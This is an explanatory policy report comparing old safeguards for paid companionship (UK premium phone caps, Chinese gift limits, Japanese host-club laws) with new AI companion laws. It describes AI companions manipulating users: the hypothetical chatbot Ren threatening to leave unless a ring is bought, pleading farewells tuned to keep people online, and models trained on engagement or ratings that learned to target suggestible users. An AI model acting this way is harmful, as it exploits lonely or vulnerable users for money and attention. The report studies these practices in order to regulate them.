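| £1 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 hours |

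Even at £1 a minute, a man who talked for two to four hours a night would reach his monthly spending limit in a night or two. The limit is the only British control that would stop him regardless of what he wanted at the time or how charming the operator was. It caps his spending at £2,880 a year, which could still hurt someone on a low income but is a small fraction of the sums in the host-club cases that reached Tokyo's consumer centre.

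EE also tells customers that people who repeatedly run up high charges may do so because of loneliness, bereavement or addiction, and lists charities that can help. The limit works without EE having to identify these people, but it covers only charges to the phone bill, so it doesn't protect a caller who pays by credit card.

### Vulnerable callers and children

Until 2015, the British code required companies not to "seek to take advantage" of vulnerable people, so the regulator had to prove intent, which was often difficult. The 2015 code removed the need to prove intent. A company now broke the rule if it took unfair advantage of a vulnerable person and could have identified the risk "with reasonable foresight". Several companies and broadcasters had objected that the first proposed wording was too broad. Some wanted penalties only for deliberate exploitation, with refunds in other cases.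 Ofcom replied that the harm to the customer is the same whether or not the exploitation is deliberate.

Replacing a rule about intent with a foresight test would matter a great deal for software that learns from its users. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out suggestible users without being instructed to. A rule about intent would not cover that, but under a foresight test the regulator could ask whether the company should have checked for it.

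The 2024 Order goes further by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to identify and reduce risks to vulnerable consumers before anything goes wrong, and to keep written policies for doing so. The draft's examples of vulnerability included age, illness and emotional distress. Google objected that it couldn't assess each customer individually and that trying would invade people's privacy. Ofcom accepted that companies could instead consider groups of people with similar needs. That seems sensible, but a company could have a good written policy while a grieving customer still spends £240 every month.

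The rules on children are stricter. Companies can't provide chatlines, sex lines or text chat to anyone under 18, and they have to verify age and refund the bill-payer if a child gets through. One reason Ofcom gave is that these services can be addictive. A company that sells other phone-paid services to children can charge at most £5 at a time and £20 a month, and must not exploit a child's "credulity, inexperience or sense of loyalty". A chatbot that pleads with its user appeals to something like that sense of loyalty.

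### Fewer complaints and fewer calls

Ofcom reports that complaints about phone-paid services fell significantly after the industry-funded regulator intervened several times. The government also judged the regulator "largely successful", according to Parallel Parliament's *Phone-paid Services Authority* (2024). But the market changed in the meantime. Large organisations such as Apple, Google and ITV now take more than 80% of the revenue, while voice services have been shrinking. Buying a game through an app store gives people less to complain about than calling a sex line did, so complaints might have fallen without any new rules.

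The clearest results come from a different trade, in which companies charge callers for connecting them to a number they could have dialled themselves, such as a bank's helpline. In September 2023 the regulator capped the charge for these calls at £40. By May 2024, 95% of them carried a single charge of £6 at most, and the number of calls and the harm to consumers had fallen considerably. The timing is good evidence that the cap helped, though tighter rules on telling callers what they were paying for may also have contributed.

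The same measures would probably not work as well on companionship services. Information and a lower price remove most of the problem with paid calls to banks because hardly anybody wants to pay for a call that could be free, whereas regular chatline users want the call itself.

### Gift limits in China

In November 2020, China's National Radio and Television Administration issued a notice on live-streamed shows and online selling. It required platforms to check the real names of people who send gifts and to stop minors from sending any. Platforms also had to limit how much a user could give at a time, per day and per month. When a user reached half of the daily or monthly limit, the platform had to issue a reminder and get confirmation, for example by text message, before accepting more. At the limit, it had to suspend the gift function. The notice let platforms set the amounts, so a platform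 could comply with limits too high to affect anyone but its richest customers.

In May 2022 four bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued opinions on gifts to streamers and the protection of minors. Platforms had one month to remove all gift-based ranking lists, and could no longer rank or recommend streamers by gifts received or rank viewers by gifts given. The opinions also restricted contests in which two streamers compete for gifts. Between 8 and 10 in the evening, when many young people are online, a streamer could hold no more than two contests, and the loser could not be made to perform a forfeit.

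Of the controls considered here, the ban on ranking lists comes closest to addressing the incentives that lead hosts to appeal for champagne at the end of the month. Without public rankings, streamers can no longer beg viewers to help them climb the list or to defend their own place among the top givers. The experiment with artificial viewers on a Chinese platform also suggested that people give partly to be seen giving. But streamers can still thank generous viewers by name, and agencies can still rank streamers privately and pay bonuses.

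Children get around the ban on gifts from minors by using their parents' accounts. China's Supreme People's Court partly addressed this in 2020 by advising courts to order refunds when a minor had, without a guardian's consent, given sums out of keeping with the child's age and understanding. Parents seeking a refund have to show that the child was using the phone.

The effect of the 2022 rules would be hard to measure by comparing gifts before and after, because the lists disappeared at the same time as the contests were cut back, and large Chinese cities were under pandemic lockdowns that spring. The platforms could get a better measure from their own records by checking whether spending fell most among viewers who had been near the top of a list.

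### Chatters on OnlyFans

A spending cap does not stop customers from being misled about who is writing to them. OnlyFans invites fans to subscribe with the words "Direct message with this user", and many fans pay for messages because they think the creator writes them. In a lawsuit filed in 2024 against OnlyFans' owner, Fenix, and several management agencies, fans allege that hired chatters wrote most or all of the replies.

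According to the complaint, the agencies promise creators far higher income without the work of talking to fans. They give chatters scripts like those used in telemarketing, and software that lets a whole team run one account. The software also stores what a fan has said, bought and asked for, so that the next person on shift can continue the conversation. The fans say this exposed their intimate messages and photographs to strangers, and that OnlyFans must have known because people were logging in to the same account from distant places.

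On 19 May 2026 a federal court in California rejected most of the claims against OnlyFans. The legal scholar Tushnet explains the court's reasons in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans*.

Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, barred the racketeering and video-privacy claims against OnlyFans. Those claims would have held the company responsible for carrying or failing to police other people's messages. Section 230 did not bar claims about OnlyFans' own promises, but those also failed. The line about direct messages was not in the terms of service, which stated that they were the entire agreement. OnlyFans had also disclosed that third parties might be involved, which defeated the fraud claim.

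The fans also relied on OnlyFans' rules for creators, which require creators to be individuals and to keep their accounts secure. But those rules expressly give no rights to anyone else, so a fan can't enforce them. Consumer-protection claims against the agencies failed because the fans hadn't identified the particular statements that misled them.

One claim against the agencies survived, and it concerned who read the fans' messages rather than who wrote them. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 bars companies that supply videos from knowingly disclosing what an identifiable customer has watched. The fans had given their full names and photographs in chats, and the agencies had allegedly let chatters see these along with the videos each fan requested.

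The court was deciding whether the complaint stated a legal claim. It did not find that chatters are rare or that fans understood the arrangement. But the ruling does show that a disclosure can protect a company even if it does little for customers. A fan sees the invitation to message the creator when he subscribes, while the warning about third parties is in the terms, which he may never read.

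A simple line above the message box could tell fans that a team replies on the creator's behalf. Some fans would stop paying and others would pay less, which is presumably why agencies don't disclose this voluntarily. Rival platforms have taken a different approach to automation. Fanvue allows AI-generated models if they are labelled, and it offers human creators an AI tool that answers messages for them.

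### When the customer already knows

There is strong evidence that telling customers who or what they are talking to changes their behaviour if they had assumed otherwise. In an experiment published in 2019, the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,000 customers of a Chinese financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as proficient human staff. When it disclosed in a single sentence at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. The calls were about loans, so the figure may not apply to companionship.

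The sentence worked because it gave people information they didn't have. If 700 of a creator's 1,000 subscribers believe that she writes her own messages, a label could change the minds of up to 700 people. The same label on a companion app could correct at most 20 people if only 20 of its 1,000 users think that a human is typing. Those 20 still deserve the truth, particularly if they are children or are confused by illness, and characters should be stopped from insisting that they are human. But a label would add nothing for users who already know, like the woman who compared her AI partner to a host at a bar and still couldn't rely on him less.

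These users may not know why the companion behaves as it does. De Freitas found that curiosity has less influence on people who sense manipulation, which suggests that a notice could help. Telling users that a character's farewells had been tested for how long they keep people online might do more than reminding them that the character is software. The notice would also lose its effect over time, as the price of a call does for regular callers, and users who badly wanted to stay could ignore it.

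The chat partner's identity would matter again if users mistook a human for an AI. Asia, the chat worker in Nairobi, suspected that some of the people writing to him thought they were confiding in an AI. If he was right, the label "this is an AI" would have confirmed their mistake. People who tell an AI things they hide from their friends would want to know that a stranger was reading.

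## Japan's laws against exploiting romantic feelings

A 2018 amendment to Japan's Consumer Contract Act lets people cancel some purchases they made for fear of losing a relationship. Since 28 June 2025, a separate law on nightlife businesses has prohibited host clubs from exploiting a customer's feelings to sell her drinks.

### The right to cancel

The 2018 amendment responded to "date sales", in which a salesperson courts people to sell them something. According to the government's outline of the amendment, the practice drew many complaints from young people. The Consumer Affairs Agency's *The booklet of Consumer Contract Act* (2019) gives the example of someone who falls in love with a man on social media. He invites them to a jewellery exhibition, then says the relationship can't continue unless they buy something.

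The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Consumer Contract Act* (2000), sets conditions that we can separate into six:

1. The consumer has little life experience.
2. She has romantic or other warm feelings for the seller.
3. She mistakenly believes that the seller feels the same.
4. The seller knows this and takes advantage of it.
5. The seller tells her that the relationship will fail unless she agrees to the contract.
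6. This overwhelms her, and she agrees as a result.

The consumer has to prove the facts, as the city of Sapporo warns in its advice to residents.

Middle-aged and elderly people can also qualify as having "little life experience", according to the booklet. In a study of this condition, the legal scholar Kubo concludes that it mainly protects the young but can also cover older people, depending on the type and difficulty of the transaction. A lawyer for Sachiko, the 42-year-old widow, would have had to argue that work and motherhood had not prepared her for a host club.

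A customer's mistaken belief is harder to prove in a host club than at a jewellery exhibition, because charming customers is openly a host's job. The club can argue that she never really believed in the romance, or the host can argue that he did love her, so she made no mistake. Either defence would defeat her claim. Even Takeyama couldn't tell what Shin felt about her, so a judge who hears about a romance years later may not be able to tell what the host felt either.

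Hosts also rarely need to make the threat the law describes. Yoshi's appeal for help, for example, didn't mention ending the relationship. Even a clear threat justifies cancelling only the orders it caused. If a host first makes the threat on the 30th, the customer needs another reason to cancel the bottles she ordered on the 10th and 20th.

Osaka Prefecture lists evidence that customers can use to support their case, as suggested by the Consumer Affairs Agency to a parliamentary committee in 2018. Customers can use messages, a diary, or notes from a consumer advice centre. They can also show that the same seller was using the same methods on other people, or that they confided in a friend at the time. But the prefecture admits that few people know about this advice and that proof is difficult, so its staff usually refer customers to a lawyer. It also says some customers don't realise anyone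 has harmed them.

A customer who proves her case can cancel the contract, and if she didn't know she could cancel when she received the drinks, she has to return only what she still gains from it. If she has already drunk the champagne, she probably has little to return. The Act also covers intermediaries working for a business, so a club can't easily avoid cancellation by pointing out that its hosts are self-employed. But the right to cancel expires one year after she becomes able to confirm the contract or five years after she made it, whichever comes first. A customer who believes in the romance for more than five years therefore loses the right to cancel her earliest purchases before she has any reason to use it.

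Another part of the Act may suit some host-club customers better because it doesn't require them to prove anything about love. It lets a consumer cancel a purchase if the seller knew the quantity was far more than she would normally need. The booklet's example is a business that sold dozens of kimonos to an elderly woman who seldom wore them. Twenty bottles for one customer in an evening might qualify. A single 600,000-yen bottle of whisky, like the one Fumi bought for her host, probably would not, because the test concerns quantity, not price.

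### What the 2025 law prohibits

Under the Consumer Contract Act, each customer has to pursue her own case, whereas the amended amusement-business law is enforced by the police and the prefectural commissions that license the clubs. In its February 2025 assessment of the bill, the National Police Agency reported that officers had found it hard to act against the clubs' methods under existing law. According to the agency's warning poster, the new rules also cover hostess clubs and other businesses that entertain customers, so they protect men as well.

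The table is based on Japanese Law Translation's *Bill to Partially Amend the Act on Control and Improvement of Amusement Businesses*, the official outline, and a June 2025 police report to Kagoshima's public safety commission.

| Conduct | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Misleading a customer about the price | Action against the club's licence |
| Exploiting her romantic feelings to make her order | Action against the club's licence |
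| Pressuring her by serving things she hasn't ordered | Action against the club's licence |
| Intimidating her into ordering or paying | Up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million |
| Pressing or enticing her into sex work in order to pay | The same criminal penalties |
| Paying for the referral of a sex worker (applies to sex businesses) | The same criminal penalties |

Exploiting romantic feelings breaks a rule that licensed clubs must follow, but it isn't a crime. The National Police Agency reserves criminal bans for conduct that harms public morals in itself, or is very likely to. It classes this exploitation as conduct that can lead to harm.

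In practice, a club may face little penalty for a first breach. Under Toyama's penalty standards, the authorities normally start with a formal instruction and suspend or revoke the club's licence if it disobeys. They can skip the instruction if the club's conduct is especially bad or it keeps breaking the rules. The host earns commission on the sale while the club's licence is at risk, so the rule depends partly on clubs disciplining the hosts who bring in their revenue.

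The romance rule resembles the 2018 test but drops the condition about life experience, so Sachiko's age and job would no longer matter. It applies if the club, knowing that a customer has warm feelings for a host and mistakenly believes he returns them, takes advantage of this with a plea that overwhelms her and makes her order. The plea must be either that the relationship will end unless she orders, or that her order is indispensable to save the host from a demotion, a transfer or some other setback at work.

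The police agency's guidance, which Kyoto Prefecture has published, makes the rule easier to apply. Admiration counts as a warm feeling, so the rule can cover a fan who supports a host the way she might support a pop star. A customer is "overwhelmed" if she is too troubled to decide freely. The host doesn't have to use the word "indispensable" if his pitch as a whole is equally urgent.

The guidance also covers a host who insists he really was in love. If he led other customers to think he liked them too, the authorities can infer that his feelings for this customer weren't genuine and that he knew she was mistaken. With that evidence, they no longer have to answer the question that Takeyama couldn't.

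But the rule may not cover some familiar appeals. A fall in the club's rankings counts as a setback, so a host can't tell a devoted customer that he will lose his place unless she buys champagne. He may still be able to tell her that two more bottles would put him in the top three, as in the message Takeoka quotes, because that describes a gain. He may also be able to promise marriage, since that differs from threatening to leave. Authorities might find an implied threat in either appeal, but a careful host could keep the threat vague.

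The criminal ban on pushing customers into sex work is broader, because it covers enticement as well as intimidation. One example in the police guidance is a host who tells a customer he wants to marry her once he succeeds, and asks her to sell sex to increase his sales. In August 2025, a 20-year-old host in Fukuoka used flattering social-media messages to urge a customer into prostitution to pay for her drinks, according to slides the National Police Agency prepared in July 2026. Police arrested him in November 2025.

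The ban on referral payments affects scouts, whom sex businesses had paid for bringing them workers. Those fees gave scouts a reason to look for women in debt. The ban removes that reason if it works, but hosts still have their own motive to collect the debts.

The law also makes it harder for a punished company to start again under another name. Since 28 November 2025, a company can't get a licence within five years of its parent or sister company losing one.

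### Tabs and billboards

Press accounts disagree about whether the 2025 law banned clubs from letting customers run up tabs. SoraNews24 reported that it did, while Unseen Japan's *Japan Tried to End the Host Club to Sex Work Pipeline* says it did not. The official outline contains no such ban. The police guidance lists tabs among the debts a club may not collect by intimidation, which would make little sense if tabs were illegal.

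The clubs had already voluntarily promised to stop offering tabs. Nobody has published figures on how many kept the promise, but several reports describe ways around it. According to Unseen Japan, which draws on an analysis by the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun, some hosts now take on the customer's tab as a personal debt and call it a private matter. Hosts and scouts also encourage women to borrow from disreputable lenders before entering the club.

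These substitutes leave the host's incentives largely unchanged, and a club that refuses all credit risks losing customers to one that doesn't. But a host still may not intimidate a customer over a debt he calls private, because the guidance also covers bills he has paid for her and money he has lent her. None of these rules caps what she can spend. A woman profiled by Mainichi ran up a ¥7 million tab (about $43,000) in one night and committed crimes to pay it, and her host still works at the same club.

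The authorities have been stricter about advertising. Because rankings encourage heavy spending, clubs may no longer advertise a host's sales, call him "number one" or put up slogans that stress competition between hosts, according to the Kagoshima report. When SoraNews24 visited a well-known advertising site in Kabukichō after the change, black tape or blank panels covered about a third of the space.

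The restriction applies to advertising that passers-by can easily see, and Unseen Japan reports that clubs can still boast about sales online. China went further by banning gift rankings, but Japanese clubs can still rank hosts internally and pay bonuses to the winners, so the month-end incentive remains.

Guidance on how hosts find customers may help more. Under it, a host who meets a woman on a dating app, hides his purpose and asks her to visit his club once they are a couple may now be guilty of illegal touting. Some people who consulted Tokyo's consumer centre had met their host through an app, so the guidance could protect customers like them before they run up a bill.

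### Fewer cases after the law

The first annual police figures on host clubs showed a sharp fall from 2024. Jiji Press's *Fewer People Accused in Japan over Host Clubs in 2025* (2026) reports the 2025 totals and the change from the previous year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People police acted against | 207 | 143 | −64 (31%) |
| Administrative penalties | 707 | 251 | −456 (64%) |
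| Consultations with police | 2,776 | 2,369 | −407 (15%) |

The fall in consultations is the most encouraging of these, because customers decide whether to ask for help, and publicity about the new law should, if anything, have prompted more of them to ask. But the law applied for only about half of 2025, and consultations were still 13% higher than in 2022, according to the police agency's slides. As with the Tokyo consultations, the count leaves out customers who don't ask for help.

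Penalties and arrests are harder to interpret, because they fall if clubs behave better, but also if police inspect them less or clubs hide their conduct better. The year 2024 may also be a poor baseline. The total in the slides is 436 people for 2023 to 2025. If that total uses the same definition as Jiji's figures, police acted against only 86 people in 2023, far fewer than in 2025.

There is some evidence that clubs have become better at avoiding detection. Customers told Mainichi that hosts now prefer voice and video calls, which leave no written evidence. More clubs ask to see a health insurance card at the door, which helps them identify plain-clothes police. Over the law's first year, Tokyo police made one arrest under the new provisions. They also made five arrests at host clubs, down from 13 in 2024.

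Police arrested more than 30 women for street prostitution between January 2026 and Unseen Japan's report about six months later, and nearly 40% of them said they were working to pay off host-club debts. The study from before the law found a similar share. The new figure therefore doesn't suggest that host-club debt has become a less common reason for selling sex. However, it represents only about a dozen women, and the total number selling sex for this reason could have fallen even if the share stayed the same.

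There is too little evidence so far to tell whether the law has worked. The police agency treats the drop in arrests as a sign of success, while Unseen Japan concludes that the law hasn't worked. The agency plans to evaluate the new rules within five years, partly by counting penalties and arrests, but those counts would leave the same ambiguity. Regular anonymous surveys of customers about their debts, or the clubs' own records of unpaid bills, would give a clearer answer.

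### Applying the test to a chatbot

To see how the 2025 romance rule would apply to software, suppose a woman has had an AI boyfriend called Ren on a companion app for three months. One evening Ren writes, "If you don't buy me the anniversary ring tonight, I can't stay with you." She buys the ring, a virtual gift that costs ¥3,000.

| Part of the 2025 rule | Does Ren's message fit? |
|---|---|
| A licensed business entertains customers on its premises | No |
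| The customer has warm feelings for the performer | Yes |
| She mistakenly believes that the performer returns them | Only if she thinks Ren has feelings |
| The business knows this and takes advantage of it | Unclear |
| The performer says the relationship will end unless she buys | Yes |
| She is too troubled to decide freely | Depends on her state of mind |
| She orders entertainment, food or drink as a result | Doubtful, since she bought a virtual ring |

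The rule doesn't apply to the app, because it governs clubs and similar premises. A legislature could extend it to software, but the parts about belief and knowledge would still be hard to apply.

A user who knows that Ren is software may still buy the ring because she can't bear to lose Ren. The rule wouldn't protect her, even though the threat worked, because she wasn't mistaken about Ren's feelings. If she does believe that Ren loves her, evidence of how Ren treats other customers would help her. Soul's AI boyfriend called many women his wife, and a regulator could use such conduct much as the Japanese guidance uses a host's flirting with other customers.

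Whether the company knew depends partly on who or what wrote the message. If a designer wrote it to sell rings to attached users, the company knew what it was doing. If the model learned to write such messages because they led to purchases, no employee may have known. A regulator could infer knowledge from sales tests or chat logs, just as a host's knowledge can be inferred from his behaviour under the guidance. The foresight test in Britain's phone rules would avoid much of this difficulty because it depends on what the company should have known.

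The 2018 right to cancel fits the purchase better because it covers contracts with businesses of any kind. The threat is also in writing, so the user has better evidence than a customer who heard it in a club. But she has to show that she has little life experience as well as a mistaken belief. Japanese Law Translation's text also refers to feelings for the business that is selling to her, and she loves Ren, not the company. A court would have to treat affection for the character as affection for its owner.

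Few people would sue over ¥3,000. Japan partly addresses this by letting certified consumer organisations ask a court to stop unfair sales practices that affect many people. If the app sent the same threat to thousands of users, one of these organisations could try to end the practice without each user having to claim a refund.

The company could also keep selling rings without the threat. Hosts in Kabukichō have reportedly switched to phrases such as "I want to see you", and Ren could say it would love a ring.

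## How AI companion rules compare with the older safeguards

Japan's nightlife law doesn't cover Ren, the hypothetical AI boyfriend, because the service isn't provided in a club. Several governments have now written rules for AI companions. Most of these rules protect children or require companies to disclose that a character is software. They contain very little about money, which was the main focus of the older rules for paid phone lines.

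### The rules and when they apply

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 2025 | All users |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors |
| Hawaii's law | In force | All users, with extra rules for minors |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors |
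| Laws in nine other US states | Passed, taking effect in 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors except in Rhode Island |
| New York's S9051B | Signed on 28 October 2026, taking effect on 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Minors, and anyone the company hasn't established is an adult |

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the company must say that it isn't. The company must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

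When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and take reasonable measures against sexual content. It must also remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, so a teenager who talked for two and a half hours every evening might never see the reminder.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. They don't have to report how long people talk, what they spend or how many try to quit. An earlier version of the bill addressed engagement more directly. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits, but neither provision is in the final law. California has since passed a second law, SB 1119, which restores audits and adds risk assessments (Brinsa, 2026,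 *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

New York's first law requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. The second, S9051B, goes much further and bars companies from offering twelve features to minors (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026). A chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals or flatter the user. It may not encourage secrecy, or use personal information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

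The definition covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from some business and technical tools, so it can include ChatGPT as well as Replika. A company may offer the listed features only to users it has verified as adults, though it can accept a user's word that they are a child. An adult who declines the check therefore gets the children's version, which has few companion features.

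Tobey, Carr and Atleson compare twelve other state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), written before New York's governor signed S9051B. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Many also require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from manipulating minors or keeping them engaged with points and rewards. Connecticut bans offering minors a chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, a test similar to the foresight test in Britain's phone rules.

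The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would apply throughout the EU. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes the proposal's main rule for chatbots that children can use. Companies would have to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, unless this was necessary for safety.

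The proposal is unlikely to be adopted before 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), which also reports that the Commission has put most competing national laws on hold for a year. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), researchers for the European Parliament, note that the EU has no framework specifically for AI companions, though its more general laws on AI, online platforms and personal data may cover them.

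China already prohibits AI companion services from inducing emotional dependence. Five government agencies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* quotes the measures as saying that services may not "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction", or damage users' real relationships. The measures also restrict AI romance involving children and require safety evaluations. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that services may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional reactions.

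### What the laws borrow and what they leave out

The table shows which of the older safeguards have an equivalent in the American laws and the EU proposal.

| Older safeguard | California's SB 243 | New York's two laws | EU KIDS Act (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price notice | No | No | Possibly, for minors |
| Running total | No | No | Possibly, for minors |
| Spending cap | No | No | Possibly, for minors |
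| Credit limit | No | No | Possibly, for minors |
| Ban on exploiting romantic feelings | No | From 2027, for minors and unchecked users | Partly, through the rule on emotional dependency |
| Identity disclosure | Yes, if the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person, and always for known minors | Yes | Already in the EU's AI Act |
| Age limit | No, but extra rules for known minors | Only for the listed features | No minimum age for chatbots |
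| Penalties on the business owner | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $25,000 per violation of the second law | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The EU column contains "possibly" because the proposal includes duties on "economic transactions", according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). Existing EU guidelines on protecting minors already cover virtual currencies and in-app purchases on online platforms (European Commission, 2026). A child who buys coins for a companion could therefore get some protection in Europe. China's measures correspond to at least two rows of the table, since they prohibit encouraging dependence and restrict children's romantic use of companions.

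Lawmakers have copied identity disclosure more widely than any other safeguard, but it does least for people who already know they are talking to software. It costs companies little and is easy to check. A spending cap is just as easy to check, but none of the American laws described here includes one.

One reason is probably the kind of harm that prompted each set of rules. Phone regulators were responding to huge bills, and Japanese legislators to women in debt. The lawmakers who wrote the AI rules were responding largely to suicides and sexual content involving children. Companion apps also take little money from most users, so there is less pressure to limit spending. But a monthly cap like the £240 limit on British phone bills wouldn't affect anyone with an ordinary $10 subscription, only the people it is meant for, who buy large amounts of virtual currency or gifts.

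The gap in credit rules is smaller, because apps don't run tabs as host clubs did, and ordinary lending rules cover credit cards. An app that let users "pay later" for gifts would need closer attention.

The evidence makes the lack of protection for adults harder to justify. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, but little scientific evidence on minors in particular. Most of the dependency research described earlier also involved adults. Adults have a stronger claim to make their own choices, which is a good argument against banning companions for them but a weaker one against a running total or a limit on manipulative selling, since adults could still use the companion under both.

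The user's age determines whether New York's second law prohibits Ren's threat to leave unless she buys him a ring. If she is 16, the law would prohibit the threat as an emotional appeal from a character that claims a relationship with her. The attorney general would not have to prove what she believed, what the company knew, or that she had bought the ring, all of which Japan's test requires. If she is 26 and has proved her age, the law doesn't restrict the threat.

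The penalties also differ. Japan can revoke a host club's licence or imprison someone for intimidation, while the American and European rules on AI companions rely mainly on fines and lawsuits against companies. New York's attorney general can also seek refunds and the surrender of profits. S9051B defines a "responsible party" as someone who controls a company's compliance, but none of its later provisions uses the term. It does let courts hold related companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid responsibility, which has a similar aim to Japan's rule on sister companies.

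### Enforcement, lawsuits and companies' own limits

Regulators have so far relied mostly on older, general laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for privacy violations that included failing to check users' ages. The fine did not address how Replika treated its users' affection.

In the United States, advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025 that Replika's design and marketing deceived users. That September the commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm and how they make money from engagement. Outsiders most need an answer to the second question, but the commission didn't accuse any of the seven companies of breaking the law.

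Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits by families who said that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children. Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots' design had caused the harm. Brinsa reports a separate case in which Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicide.

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, a stricter limit than most laws set. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT the same autumn. Companies can make such changes faster than legislatures can, but they can also reverse them. Neither change limits what adults spend.

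### Where engagement ends and dependency begins

The EU proposal would ban designs likely to create emotional dependency, but not emotional engagement. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and promises always to be there. When the child feels misunderstood, it encourages them to come back and talk. No single message looks harmful, but after several months the child may rely on the companion and see less of other people.

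A legal test based on long hours of use or fondness would classify successful companions as harmful. A workable definition has to require both that users have difficulty cutting down and that some harm results.

But a company can't apply that definition to a message before sending it, because nobody knows in advance whether "I missed you" will contribute to dependency. The same sentence may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and Roeingh makes a similar point about age. So legislators have to choose between two kinds of rule. New York prohibits particular kinds of output whether or not they cause dependency. Europe's proposal would require companies to avoid an outcome and leave them to work out which designs produce it.

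New York's approach gives companies clearer instructions but also covers some kind replies. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child confides in a chatbot and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The reply could be encouragement or illegal flattery. The law refers to features that produce such output "at any point", so a company can't tell whether a single lapse would break it.

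The European approach could still allow a chatbot to tell a child who confided in it that it was proud of her, but it might also let a company argue that no particular feature made anybody dependent. Japan's nightclub rule is narrower than either approach because it bans two specific pleas by hosts. A legislature could do the same for software, for example by banning messages that express hurt when a user leaves or that make affection conditional on a purchase. Companies could test for both kinds of message, and the chatbot could still tell the child it was proud of her.

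Memory is especially difficult to regulate. A companion that remembers a user's frightening exam can ask how it went, which makes it both more useful and more like a friend. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example, also in Brinsa, of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a sweet containing peanuts. New York's law might bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. The EU proposal's safety exception avoids this problem.

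### Testing for harm over months

A company can run some tests before launch by having software play users who say goodbye, mention a new friend or run out of money, then checking whether the character pleads, sulks or asks for a purchase. De Freitas and colleagues tested farewells in this way. The simulated conversations could cover several months of invented events and include lonely or suggestible users. Such tests show how the character behaves, but not whether real users lose sleep or neglect their friends.

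To learn whether a character that says "I missed you" creates dependency, a company needs to compare real users over a long period. It could randomly give half of its new adult users a version without the phrase and follow both groups for six months. It would count repeated deletions and reinstallations, spending above a limit the user had set, and conversations in the middle of the night. It would also ask users whether they had tried to cut down and how often they saw other people. No single measure is enough, since a night nurse, for example, may have good reason to talk at 3 a.m.

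If 2% of users became dependent without the phrase and 3% with it, the test would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Chai's retention tests used larger groups, so a large company could run such a test, but an app with 2,000 users could not. The EU proposal partly accounts for this by exempting small companies from monitoring after launch, but their apps can still harm users. Regulators could let small companies pool their results or use designs that larger companies had already tested.

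A company that surveyed only the people who stayed through the test would miss those who left. If a tenth of the remaining users left each month, nearly half of the original users would be gone after six months. Some would have lost interest, while others might have deleted the app because they couldn't control their use of it.

Deliberately exposing children to a design that might make them dependent would be wrong, but a company could switch off a suspect feature for a random half of the children already using it and see whether they slept more or saw more of their friends. It should decide beforehand what result would make it remove the feature for everyone. Otherwise, if it found that the feature made users more dependent but also less likely to leave, it would be tempted to keep the feature.

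### Rules for the incentive itself

A company that removed every harmful phrase could still train its model to maximise engagement, and the model could learn new phrases that have the same effect. Roeingh notes that the EU proposal doesn't expressly address training. New York's second law prohibits output that optimises engagement only when it does so at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could therefore optimise for longer conversations as much as it liked within guardrails it had written itself.

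A legislature could ban companies from training on any engagement signals, such as whether a user wrote back or stayed longer. Such a ban would have ruled out the reward model that lengthened Chai's conversations the most. But it could also remove useful information, since people often stop replying when a chatbot is confused or rude. Companies might turn to thumbs-up ratings instead, and training on such ratings led the model tested by Williams and colleagues to manipulate suggestible users.

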